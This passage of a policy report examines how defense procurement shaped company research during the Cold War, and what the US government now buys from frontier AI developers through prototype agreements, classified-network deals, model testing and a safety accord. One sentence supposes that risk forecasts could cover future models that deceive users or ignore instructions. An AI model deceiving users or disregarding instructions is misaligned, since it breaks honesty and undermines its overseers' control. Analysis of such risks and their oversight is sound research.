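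Cioaca also finds that 81% of companies that won an R&D contract later received a noncompetitive production contract, compared with 35% of those that never won an R&D contract. Large, capable companies may win more of both, so the difference is weak evidence that R&D contracts led to production contracts.

Public contracts led companies to publish more papers that rivals' patents cited but their own patents did not, on work they had not patented. Companies would normally have little commercial reason to pay for such research, but the contracts seem to have supported it, at least when a large order might follow.

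### Why the effect weakened

The government has gradually separated research from production. The share of production contract dollars awarded without competition fell from 57% in 1980 to 34% in 2020. Laws passed in the 1980s and 1990s encouraged competition and the purchase of commercial products, partly to reduce costs and make contracting fairer.

Science also became less important for winning contracts. Companies that published no research received 6% of contract dollars in 1980 and 42% in 2015. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that R&D contracts had a stronger effect on publications before the reforms.

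Belenzon and Cioaca suspect that the separation also made it harder to turn research into products. Between 2001 and 2020, the share of contract money that the government committed and later withdrew rose from 3% to 5%. Some of this may reflect failed projects, but agencies also withdraw money when they close finished contracts. The argument that the reforms weakened companies' incentives is stronger than the one that they caused more projects to fail.

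### What an R&D contract is worth to shareholders

If R&D contracts lead to profitable orders, investors should value them at more than they pay. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, test this using share prices after the government announced R&D awards to listed companies between 1984 and 2015. They estimate that shareholders valued the average contract at 19 times its maximum revenue.

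Contract values varied enormously around the average. Only 7.5% of the companies received any of the most valuable quarter of contracts. In an earlier version of the study, which appears in Cioaca's dissertation and covers 239 companies, a contract at the 5th percentile was worth 12% of its potential revenue, and one at the 95th percentile was worth almost 77 times its potential revenue. The median was 5.9 times potential revenue for larger companies and 0.79 times for smaller ones.

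The value of a contract predicted later noncompetitive production contracts, but only for large companies or those that could manufacture. This fits the theory of guaranteed demand well.

The figure of 19 is less certain than the general pattern. Share prices change for many reasons, and about half of the awards came with a fall in the company's shares relative to the market. Arora and colleagues think it unlikely that winning a contract makes a company less valuable, so they use statistical assumptions to separate the effect of the award from other news. The result is similar under several alternative assumptions, but it estimates what investors expected to earn, not how much research the companies did. Some of the shareholders' gain may also come from high prices that taxpayers pay later.

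### Defense purchases as ordinary sales

Draca studies all defense contracts, most of which were for goods and services other than research. He uses Pentagon records from 1966 to 2003 and concentrates on companies that received defense contracts in every year he observed them. To find changes in a company's contracts that the company did not cause, he combines its product mix ten years earlier with the Pentagon's current spending on each product.

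His main estimate is that a 10% increase in defense contracts raised both patents and company-funded R&D by about 0.7%. These effects are small partly because defense made up only about 5% of the companies' sales. Per dollar, defense sales produced about twice as many patents as civilian sales and about as much company-funded R&D.

The R&D result is evidence against crowding out, since companies did not cut their own research when they sold more to the military. But it also suggests that military sales affected company-funded research in much the same way as sales to other customers.

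The effect was largest at the start of President Reagan's military buildup. Draca calculates that the defense sector accounted for 11.4% of the growth in patents per dollar of sales between 1981 and 1984, and for 6.5% of the growth in R&D per dollar of sales. Defense was about 4% of the companies' output. Later cuts slowed the growth of both measures by around 2%. He warns that these figures do not show that military procurement is a good innovation policy, because he did not compare its cost with the cost of alternatives such as tax credits.

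### Evidence from abroad

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2021) uses changes in defense research spending to estimate the effect of public R&D money in general. Its data cover industries in several rich countries and 12,539 French companies between 1980 and 2015. In France, according to Cioaca's summary, each extra euro of public money led companies to spend about 85 cents more on their own R&D.

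This is the highest of the main estimates. It combines grants with contracts, so it cannot show whether companies were responding to cheaper research or to the prospect of orders. French companies may also relate to their government differently than American ones do. Still, the estimate makes it less likely that crowding in happens only with Pentagon procurement.

### Small companies and open topics

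The results for small companies are less consistent. Cioaca cites Wallsten (2000), which found that awards from the federal Small Business Innovation Research program replaced the recipients' own R&D spending. The program funds early work at small companies, many of which have no factory and little chance of winning a large production contract.

How an agency chooses topics may matter too. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, studies Air Force competitions within the same program. The Air Force specified the technology it wanted in some competitions and let companies propose any idea in others. The study covers 7,229 proposals from 3,170 companies between 2017 and 2019.

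Howell and colleagues compare companies that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win a later defense contract outside the program. Private investors apparently added money after the public award, but this does not show that the companies spent more on research.

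Open topics probably help when companies know of possibilities that officials have not considered. But open competitions may attract different companies than detailed requests do, so comparing winners and losers of the same competition is more reliable than comparing open and specified topics.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different kinds of public money, which probably do not all have the same effect. A competition for a missile contract makes companies spend their own money before anyone wins. An R&D contract awarded without a competition pays for work that the company might already have planned. A purchase of finished goods mainly increases the company's sales.

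This may also explain why Draca finds more patents and Belenzon and Cioaca do not. Equipment purchases reward companies for improving products, which often leads to patents. R&D contracts pay for some of that development directly, so companies may have less reason to fund it themselves.

Training researchers takes years, so the supply of scientists cannot grow quickly, and a sudden rise in public spending may raise salaries more than it increases research. Draca cites this as the main argument for crowding out. Company R&D budgets could even rise, because the same scientists would cost more.

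Most of these studies compare companies that won contracts with companies that did not. If the winners hired researchers away from the losers, the studies would show an increase even though the country's total research had not changed. The result for renowned scientists is especially open to this doubt.

### Companies with mostly private customers

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sold mainly to private customers. Federal contracts averaged only 3% of sales among the contractors in Cioaca's sample. Public contracts can therefore influence a company's research even if the company does not depend on the government.

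But a company with a booming private business may not change its research plans for the prospect of a modest government sale. It may also have already planned the research and use the public money for something else. Lichtenberg's result for noncompetitive R&D contracts suggests that companies sometimes do this.

The finding about scientific publications is more encouraging for a sponsor that wants research with little commercial value. Contracts increased unprotected research that rivals could use, and they should be least likely to replace companies' own spending on research of this kind. Frontier AI developers might respond the same way if a government made such research a condition of a large purchase.

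The company's contribution would still depend on expected sales. When DARPA offered research money with little prospect of a production contract, companies did not publish more. A sponsor with no large order to offer will probably have to pay the full cost of the research it wants.

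## How much did the sponsor control, and what happened when it withdrew?

Military sponsors closely controlled the work they ordered. Secrecy hid much of that work from the public, including one contractor's doubts about its own weapon. There is much less evidence that sponsors controlled research that companies funded themselves. When the Department of Defense cut its research spending around 1970, universities suffered lasting losses. The best-documented company laboratories survived the cuts, and their later troubles had mostly commercial causes.

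### Did military money distort science?

The historian Paul Forman opened this debate in 1987 with an article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. He argued that military money had changed the content of American physics as well as its size. Stuart Leslie extended the argument in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford. Hounshell (1997) recounts that Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, in their reviews of Leslie's book, then contested the idea that military money had distorted research.

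Much of Forman's evidence concerns money. Kaiser (2020), in an MIT lecture on the article, says that funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defense agencies paid for 96% of academic research in basic physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between. These figures count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency, which is reasonable because it ran the nuclear weapons complex. But the commission also paid for particle accelerators, and most of what physicists did with them had no military use.

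Kaiser adds that the number of new physics PhDs grew twice as fast after the war as the number in other fields, and later fell more sharply. Public money evidently affected how many people became physicists, but it is harder to show that they studied the wrong problems.

Leslie looked more closely at the research itself. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), an Understanding Society blog essay on his book, describes his histories of large university laboratories for radio, computing, materials and weapons. Leslie concluded that military technology had defined the critical problems for a generation of scientists and engineers. Even people at MIT who had benefited from military sponsorship began to worry that the armed services' needs had set the pattern for engineering education.

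The other side emphasizes scientists' freedom. In *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, Kevles writes that the Department of Defense listened to leading academics about what was worth studying and funded the people they thought most capable. The Office of Naval Research supported botanists, logicians and astronomers. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles finds that physics flourished and became more diverse, with particle physics growing alongside electronics.

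Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tests the distortion argument in Forman's own field. Her main case is the physicist Marlan Scully, who worked on military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and each kind of work helped the other. Scully is only one physicist, and his prominence may have given him more freedom than most.

Military sponsors also funded some research that reached conclusions they did not want. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, cite a military-funded study based on interviews with Soviet refugees, which concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Heyck and Kaiser read the later scholarship as showing that military patronage made a great deal of research possible without determining its results.

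The two sides are partly talking about different things. A physicist could choose problems freely even while military budgets determined how many physicists there were and what equipment they had. Forman and Leslie make a good case that the money shaped which fields grew. Showing that scientists neglected better questions would require knowing what the same people would have done with equally generous civilian funding, and no such comparison exists.

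Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, writes that the harmful effects of military funding reached "even corporate research", but her essay discusses no companies. The argument is also hard to apply to companies. Without military work, a university scientist might have followed curiosity, but an engineer at RCA would probably have worked on something RCA could sell. If the Army's micromodule program distorted research at RCA, it did so mainly by taking engineers away from commercial products.

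### How sponsors used their control

Under an R&D contract, the sponsor chose the topic. The Department of Defense also had some say over contractors' independent research and development (IR&D). In October 1970 Congress barred the department from reimbursing a contractor's IR&D unless the secretary of defense saw a "potential relationship" to a military function. Congress relaxed this test in 1991. A company could still study anything at its own expense, so the rule affected its choice of topic only by changing what the research cost the company.

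Secrecy had mixed effects. According to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson traces the field of nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders combined secret work on missile defense with open research at universities, and in that case a secret program led to a good deal of public science. But only people with a clearance could check the secret part. Bell Labs put some of its history of missile defense into a separately bound classified supplement.

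Protests during the Vietnam War led many campuses to end classified research, as Understanding Society notes. Defense money then became more concentrated at companies and at nonprofit centers kept at a distance from universities, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. If so, the protests mostly moved classified research to places where outsiders had even less chance of examining it.

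*Management and Overall Approach*, part of the history Bell Labs wrote for the Army in 1975, describes their day-to-day relationship on the Safeguard missile defense system as open, frank and informal. They negotiated changes to the system's requirements and recorded them formally, but shared most information in ordinary conversation. A single Army program manager settled disagreements among the many offices involved. Bell Labs was stricter with its own software subcontractors. Its supervisors rated the subcontractors' work every month, and the ratings determined the subcontractors' fee.

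The Army sometimes insisted on features that the engineers thought useless. It asked for controls to hold fire or destroy an interceptor in flight because these had been useful against aircraft, but they were ineffective in missile defense. A government committee on nuclear safety also forced Bell Labs to redesign launch controls that it had already released for manufacture. Bell Labs complained that the committee should have stated its requirements earlier.

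The project also pulled people toward development. Safeguard needed several thousand people at its peak, and testing took most of the time and money. Managers kept the main technology fixed so that reliable equipment would be ready on schedule. This was sensible for a weapon, but it gave researchers little chance to use better ideas they had partway through.

### Bell Labs and Safeguard

By 1970 Bell Labs wanted to leave missile defense. The Nixon administration had replaced an earlier system, Sentinel, with Safeguard, which was supposed to protect Minuteman missiles in their silos and bombers on their bases, and to defend the country more widely against a small Chinese attack. Early that year Bell Labs and the Army exchanged letters about a plan for Bell Labs to finish its work on Safeguard's second phase and then gradually withdraw.

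White House officials thought this was because the work was coming to involve management rather than advanced technology, and because the company disliked the bad publicity. But on April 9, Julius Molnar, Bell's executive vice president, and Brockway McMillan, who ran its military development, gave White House staff a different reason at a meeting in the office of Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser. Six days later, Kissinger (1970), in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, told President Nixon that Bell Labs now doubted whether the system could do its job.

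Their objections were specific:

- **Minuteman missiles.** Six to ten Soviet missiles could destroy the radars that guided the defense. Molnar and McMillan conceded that the Soviets would need better warheads for this, but expected them to have these before Safeguard was ready.
- **Attacks from China.** Safeguard's long-range radar could not tell a warhead from a decoy such as a balloon. The defense would have to wait until the objects entered the atmosphere, which would shrink the protected area to about 200 miles around each site.
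- **Bombers.** Submarines could defeat the defense by firing missiles on low trajectories, if the Soviets made a major effort to prepare for such an attack.

They thought Bell Labs' components were coming along well and that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications. But engineers had designed the components for Sentinel, delays meant the system would face more advanced missiles, and the government was advertising abilities that no version had been designed to have. Fixes such as extra radars would be expensive or take a long time.

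The White House reacted with suspicion. Laurence Lynn, the aide who attended the meeting, wrote that critics had been making the same arguments in public for at least a year, and he could not believe the company had suddenly developed a conscience. He called its account self-serving because it blamed everyone except Bell. He also disputed part of it, since Sentinel had been meant to defend Minuteman too. He wondered whether Bell Labs was worried about rising costs or had found a serious technical problem it was not admitting. Kissinger agreed that the arguments were neither new nor impressive, but thought they could be devastating coming from the company in charge of building the system.

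Lynn may have been right about Bell's motives, but Bell's argument, though familiar, could still be correct. In January, Lynn had told Kissinger that the president's own science advisers had reached a similar conclusion. Lynn (1970), in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, reported that they considered Safeguard's components a poor choice for protecting Minuteman against the advanced threat expected in the late 1970s, and that they preferred other designs the Army was already studying. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, lists both the advisers and Bell Labs among the insiders who doubted Safeguard.

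Bell Labs could say this to its customer probably mainly because of AT&T's telephone revenue. Government work was a small part of the laboratory's income, and AT&T would have survived easily without it. A contractor that depended on Army orders would have been taking a much bigger risk. Bell Labs had also already decided to leave, so it had no future missile defense orders to protect. The government still needed the company's help, and Lynn worried about how hard it would be to hand over the management to anyone else.

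Bell Labs arranged its exit before its executives explained their doubts to the White House, so it is unclear whether the doubts led to the exit or the executives felt free to speak because they were already leaving. The only account of the meeting comes from officials who distrusted the executives.

The memos mention no penalty for the company. It lost some credibility at the White House, where the guess in a note at the end of Kissinger's memo was that the real reasons were "their scientists & P.R. fears". The public lost more, because it did not hear what Molnar and McMillan had said. Lynn thought the news would "seal the fate of the program", and both memos were secret.

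Bell Labs then stayed to finish the job. Its 1975 account presents Safeguard as proof that a company can deliver a huge weapons system on schedule and to specification. This is consistent with what its executives had said in 1970, when they questioned whether a system that met the specifications would be of much use, not whether the specifications could be met. Bell Labs was independent enough to raise that question in private, but it did not raise it in public or stop building the system.

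### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts around 1970

Congress was meanwhile trying to limit the military's role in research. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred spending the fiscal 1970 defense research budget on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to reduce military influence on universities. But it did not mention universities, and it also applied to research in companies and the military's own laboratories.

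People disagreed from the start about how much the clause would matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969), which credited the clause to Senator Fulbright, said it could end most of Harvard's defense grants but probably would not. Physics Today found that some campus researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence, while others worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep the money, they would have to defend it to student protesters.

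The Pentagon ordered a review of every project but did not define a "direct and apparent" relationship. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* describes the confusion that followed. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. In the Navy, the first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 physics projects, and the final reviewers rejected 47. ARPA read the law more broadly and rejected nothing, including a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioral science.

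The armed services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. About half of the rejected projects were due to receive a total of $8.8 million in fiscal 1970, a little over 2% of that year's research funds. The Air Force dropped 26 projects in nuclear physics. The Navy ended a 14-year study of tooth decay, partly because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough for it to matter. GAO pointed out that the eventual loss would be larger, since the services would probably have renewed many of the rejected projects. Its summary does not give the number of rejected projects at companies.

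The budget cuts mattered more than the amendment. In a reply printed in Physics Today, the Air Force said that the questionable projects were worth far less than the amount it had to cut anyway, so it used section 203 mainly to decide what to cut. Kevles attributes the wider squeeze to an alliance of liberals who wanted research on social problems and conservatives who thought science had become too expensive. By the mid-1970s the federal R&D budget was 20% smaller than in 1967 after inflation, and more of it went to health, energy and the environment.

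Congress dropped the amendment the next year, but Kevles writes that the Pentagon "took it lastingly to heart". This is plausible, because officials who have had to justify every project in writing may avoid projects that are hard to explain, even after the requirement ends.

The best evidence on the effects again comes from universities. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that military funding for university research fell by almost two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many of them went into industry.

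Companies therefore gained some researchers at first. In the fields that had depended most on military money, defense patents that drew on science increased for a while, then declined for a long time. Fewer new PhDs joined the defense industry. A company laboratory could lose from these cuts even if it kept all its own government contracts, because universities trained the people it would later want to hire.

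### After the Cold War

The end of the Cold War removed a reason to fund research with no direct military use. In 1989 Congress agreed to pay $5.9 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, but it canceled the project in 1993. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding it if the United States still had a scientific rival like the Soviet Union. Kevles also blames domestic politics, since most of the contracts had gone to only five states and the collider had little support elsewhere in Congress.

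The change was larger for companies, but less visible. Federal money for their R&D fell steeply from the late 1980s, and the separation of research from production contracts made the remaining money less likely to lead to a large order. That weakened the business case for a laboratory even where its research contract survived. The separation took several decades, so its effect on any one laboratory is hard to isolate.

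### What happened at company laboratories?

Weapons and Warfare names Westinghouse, General Electric, Honeywell and Raytheon as companies that suffered in the cuts around 1970 because they relied on a single source of funds, and says they later reduced this dependence. The account is unsigned and does not separate the companies' research laboratories from the rest of their business, so it is weak evidence that the cuts damaged research.

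At Bell Labs the withdrawal was partly the company's own choice, and telephone revenue more than made up for the lost contracts. The laboratory was still growing in the early 1980s. Its serious trouble came with the breakup of the Bell System, which had little to do with missile defense.

IBM never faced a sudden withdrawal of federal funding during its rise. The federal share of its R&D fell in the late 1960s because IBM was spending so much more of its own money, not because the government was paying less.

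RCA's laboratory declined because foreign competition was cutting into the company's profits. The Department of Defense was offering electronics laboratories more money at the time, so RCA is the strongest counterexample to the view that laboratories declined because they lost contracts.

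## What do governments buy from frontier AI developers today?

Governments mostly pay frontier AI developers for the use of their models and for help adapting them to military and office work. The US Department of Defense has also ordered prototypes, under agreements that include a few tasks on the risks of future models. No publicly known award is specifically for alignment or security research. Officials who want such work usually have their own staff test the models or ask the developers to do it at the developers' expense.

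The main American arrangements differ in what the government gets and in who pays:

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements, 2025 | Military prototypes, briefings, exercises and risk forecasts | Department of Defense, about $2 million per company at signing |
| Classified-network agreements, 2026 | Use of models on secret networks | Probably the Department of Defense, at undisclosed prices |
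| OneGov deals, 2025 | Use of chatbots across the government | Federal agencies, at $1 or less |
| Genesis Mission, 2026 | AI and computing for scientists | Federal agencies, with contributions from companies |
| Model testing, since 2024 | Access to models before release | No announced payment |
| White House accord, 2026 | Promises of safety teams and outside audits | The companies |

### The 2025 prototype agreements

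The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). CDAO mentioned the companies' work on the risks of AI, but said the awards were meant to speed up the military's adoption of their technology. Anthropic likewise described its award as a chance to prototype capabilities for national security, and pointed to the versions of Claude it offers government customers.

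All four are other transaction agreements for a fixed amount, so the companies have no automatic right to recover IR&D costs under them.

The public knew little about the tasks until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government.

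Most of the work described in these papers is product development. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that a CDAO official told reporters OpenAI would develop "agentic workflows", software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Under all four agreements, the companies are also expected to keep refining their models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

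The department also buys advice. The companies brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on the department's plans for AI. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join military staff in tabletop exercises, playing through an imagined situation.

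Besides payment, the companies may receive military test data and briefings on operations, threats and future plans. This information could be worth more than the payment, since a developer that knows what the military intends to buy can direct its own research toward it. Cold War contractors gained similar information from the technical reviews of their independent research and development (IR&D).

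The task closest to alignment research in the agreements is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies help the department foresee dangers from their next models and features, in order "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks". These forecasts could cover models that deceive their users or ignore instructions, but they are advice based mainly on what the company already knows. The Intercept mentions no duty to run new experiments, correct the problems or publish the findings.

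Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the whole idea. She told The Intercept that the developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored speculative dangers that suit the companies. She would prefer independent assessments. A company that hopes for further orders does have a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to understate its product's faults. But nobody outside the company knows as much about a model it has not yet released. The forecasts are probably useful, though much less so to officials who can't check them against another source.

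The OpenAI agreement also covers testing, evaluating and refining "mission models" for national security. This might include alignment research in the narrow sense of checking whether a model does what a military user intends. One version described these models as having "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon say they never agreed on. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the entire description in the version signed on February 27, 2026. The government also blacked out a section headed "System Oversight", which does not appear in the released papers for Google and xAI.

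The armed services have their own reasons to care about reliability. The Marine Corps has told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", and a Pentagon task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months before the department approved it in December 2024. But the department did that study itself instead of paying a developer to do it.

### Ceilings and money

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The money it has legally committed, or obligated, can be far less.

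At signing, the department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling. By March 31, 2026, it had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its commitment by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal awards. The award now looks much like the other large Pentagon technology contracts with which Breaking Defense contrasted it, where the department often announces a huge sum but guarantees only a small part.

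That update came a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. Either the expansion brought no new money at first, or the money appears somewhere else.

The other three awards began the same way. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows no increase by August 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists the Google award as worth up to the same amount, although the announced figure was $200 million. The fourth recipient was AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). xAI almost certainly contracts through this company, because the award has the same date as the announcement and the next number in the series.

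At signing, the government had committed, but not yet paid, about $8 million in total to the four companies, out of a possible $800 million. OpenAI claimed recurring revenue of $10 billion a year at the time, so its share was about 0.02% of that, too little to support a laboratory.

In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, also committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. This probably means teaching staff to use the software, though the description is too short to be certain. The sum was more than the department had committed under the much better-known prototype agreement.

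Money can also reach a developer through another contractor. CDAO noted in 2025 that military staff were already using generative AI through a service powered by the company Ask Sage and through the Maven Smart System. A developer may earn money when its model runs inside another company's product, but award records in the developer's own name would not show that income. The $8 million is therefore a good measure of the prototype agreements but not of the developers' total military sales.

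### Models for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies, and Oracle joined later the same day. The War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gives the full list in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over limits on military use.

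The department is buying a service, not research. The agreements let the military put the companies' AI to any "lawful operational use" on networks that carry secret and other sensitive data. OpenAI's February agreement also lets the company send engineers to work with military users, including at combat commands. Their job is to get the system working, though they may also learn a good deal about how models fail under demanding conditions.

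Presumably the department pays for all this, but nobody has published the prices. Officials gave no contract values in May, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details, so some prices may not have been set at the time of the announcement.

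The agreements show that a prototype award can lead to later orders but does not guarantee them. Three of the four companies with 2025 awards went on to the classified networks, where the prototypes became the basis for the tools. Five companies without a 2025 award also gained access, while Anthropic, the fourth award holder, was left out. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. A frontier developer therefore has less assurance of later orders than IBM had with SAGE.

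The working group that the department planned at the time might matter more for safety. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes it as a forum where developers, cloud companies and officials would discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. The group could help identify research that the military needs, but OpenAI mentions no budget for research.

### Chatbots for a dollar

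The government pays the developers almost nothing for everyday work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, arranged for all three branches of government to use Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google then charged each agency $0.47 for Gemini through 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. If all 441 federal agencies had signed up, Google would have earned about $207.

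These deals are part of a program called OneGov. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that the GSA had agreed to extend some of them by August 2026. The companies probably hope that federal employees will come to rely on their products and that agencies will later pay normal prices. Until then, the companies bear the cost of running the models, which leaves them less money for research.

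The military has its own portal, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people used in its first five months. ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, joined Gemini there on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). With three competing models on one portal, no developer can easily charge much more than the others.

### The Genesis Mission

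The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it and chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. This public research funding is much larger than the prototype agreements. But the projects use AI to study other subjects, so a better understanding of the models themselves would mostly be a by-product.

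*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes a program in which companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later, instead of winning contracts to do the work. Some provide computing power. In July 2026 Google announced a contribution of $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units developers use to charge for access to a model.

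Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology company Thoughtworks, gave this description. He called the arrangement refreshing and said that a company first invests and "then the revenue will flow". He may be right, but he gave no date or amount for the revenue, and his company sells services to the government.

Google contributed credits with a list price of $40 million, about five times what the Pentagon had committed at signing to all four developers combined. Credits cost a company less than their list price, especially if it has spare computing capacity, so Google's actual cost was less than $40 million. Even so, in this program a frontier developer is supporting public research, rather than the government supporting the developer's research.

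When Lockheed spent its own money to compete for the C-5A, it knew which aircraft the Air Force wanted and roughly how large the order would be. A company that gives credits to scientists knows less about what it will gain. At most, it can reasonably expect researchers to get used to its models.

### Testing before release

The US government's main technical body for AI safety is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The center examines what the models can do and helps the companies improve their security.

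The announcement mentioned no payment in either direction. Each side seems to cover its own costs, with the government paying its testers and the company providing the model and some staff time. The company gets a security review from experts who may know about threats that it doesn't, and the government gets an early look at new capabilities.

This testing is probably the closest the government comes to supporting security research that directly benefits a developer. It also meets one criterion for independence fairly well, because public testers' salaries don't depend on the developer's profits. But it adds nothing to the developer's own research budget, and the developer can withdraw because the agreement is voluntary.

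CAISI also has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If CAISI split its entire budget among the five developers, each would get at most $2 million, and nothing would be left for staff. A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year from 2027. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need.

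Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models with its own researchers.

The terms of government reviews are not always public. An administration official said that a voluntary framework for disclosing and reviewing frontier models was complete by August 1, 2026. A week later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy was still asking the Commerce Department for the text (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

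### The White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments on AI safety but no dates. The dates followed in December, after the companies met with a government task force led by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

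| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

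The companies pay for all of it, and they choose and hire the auditors. No deadline requires the auditors to finish. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, which is also a familiar problem in financial auditing.

The accord may still raise spending on safety. If six competitors all have to form a team and hire an auditor, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. A government can sometimes get more safety work this way than by paying for it, particularly from rich companies. But each company pays for the work out of its commercial margin, and since the promises are voluntary, a company in financial trouble could quietly do less.

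Monitoring and auditing also differ from research. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standards, but if nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer intends, an audit can only confirm that the problem exists.

### Federal spending on AI as a whole

The government's total AI budget is growing fast, though little of it seems to go directly to frontier developers. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, reports that federal agencies had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. The contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion over the same period. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

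The commitments came to about 8% of the potential value, compared with 1% in the four prototype agreements. But agencies may never spend most of the $91.8 billion.

These totals are rough. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, give the 2024 commitments as $355 million but report the same 966% growth, which fits only the $675 million figure. They also cited the 2026 total in June, three months before the fiscal year ended. The totals depend even more on what counts as an AI contract. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counts $5.6 billion over three years, or almost $1.9 billion a year, and finds growth of only 6%.

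By any of these counts, AI is a small part of what the government buys. Total federal contract spending will probably pass $1 trillion for the first time in fiscal 2026, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis cited in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). The $7.2 billion would be about 0.7% of that.

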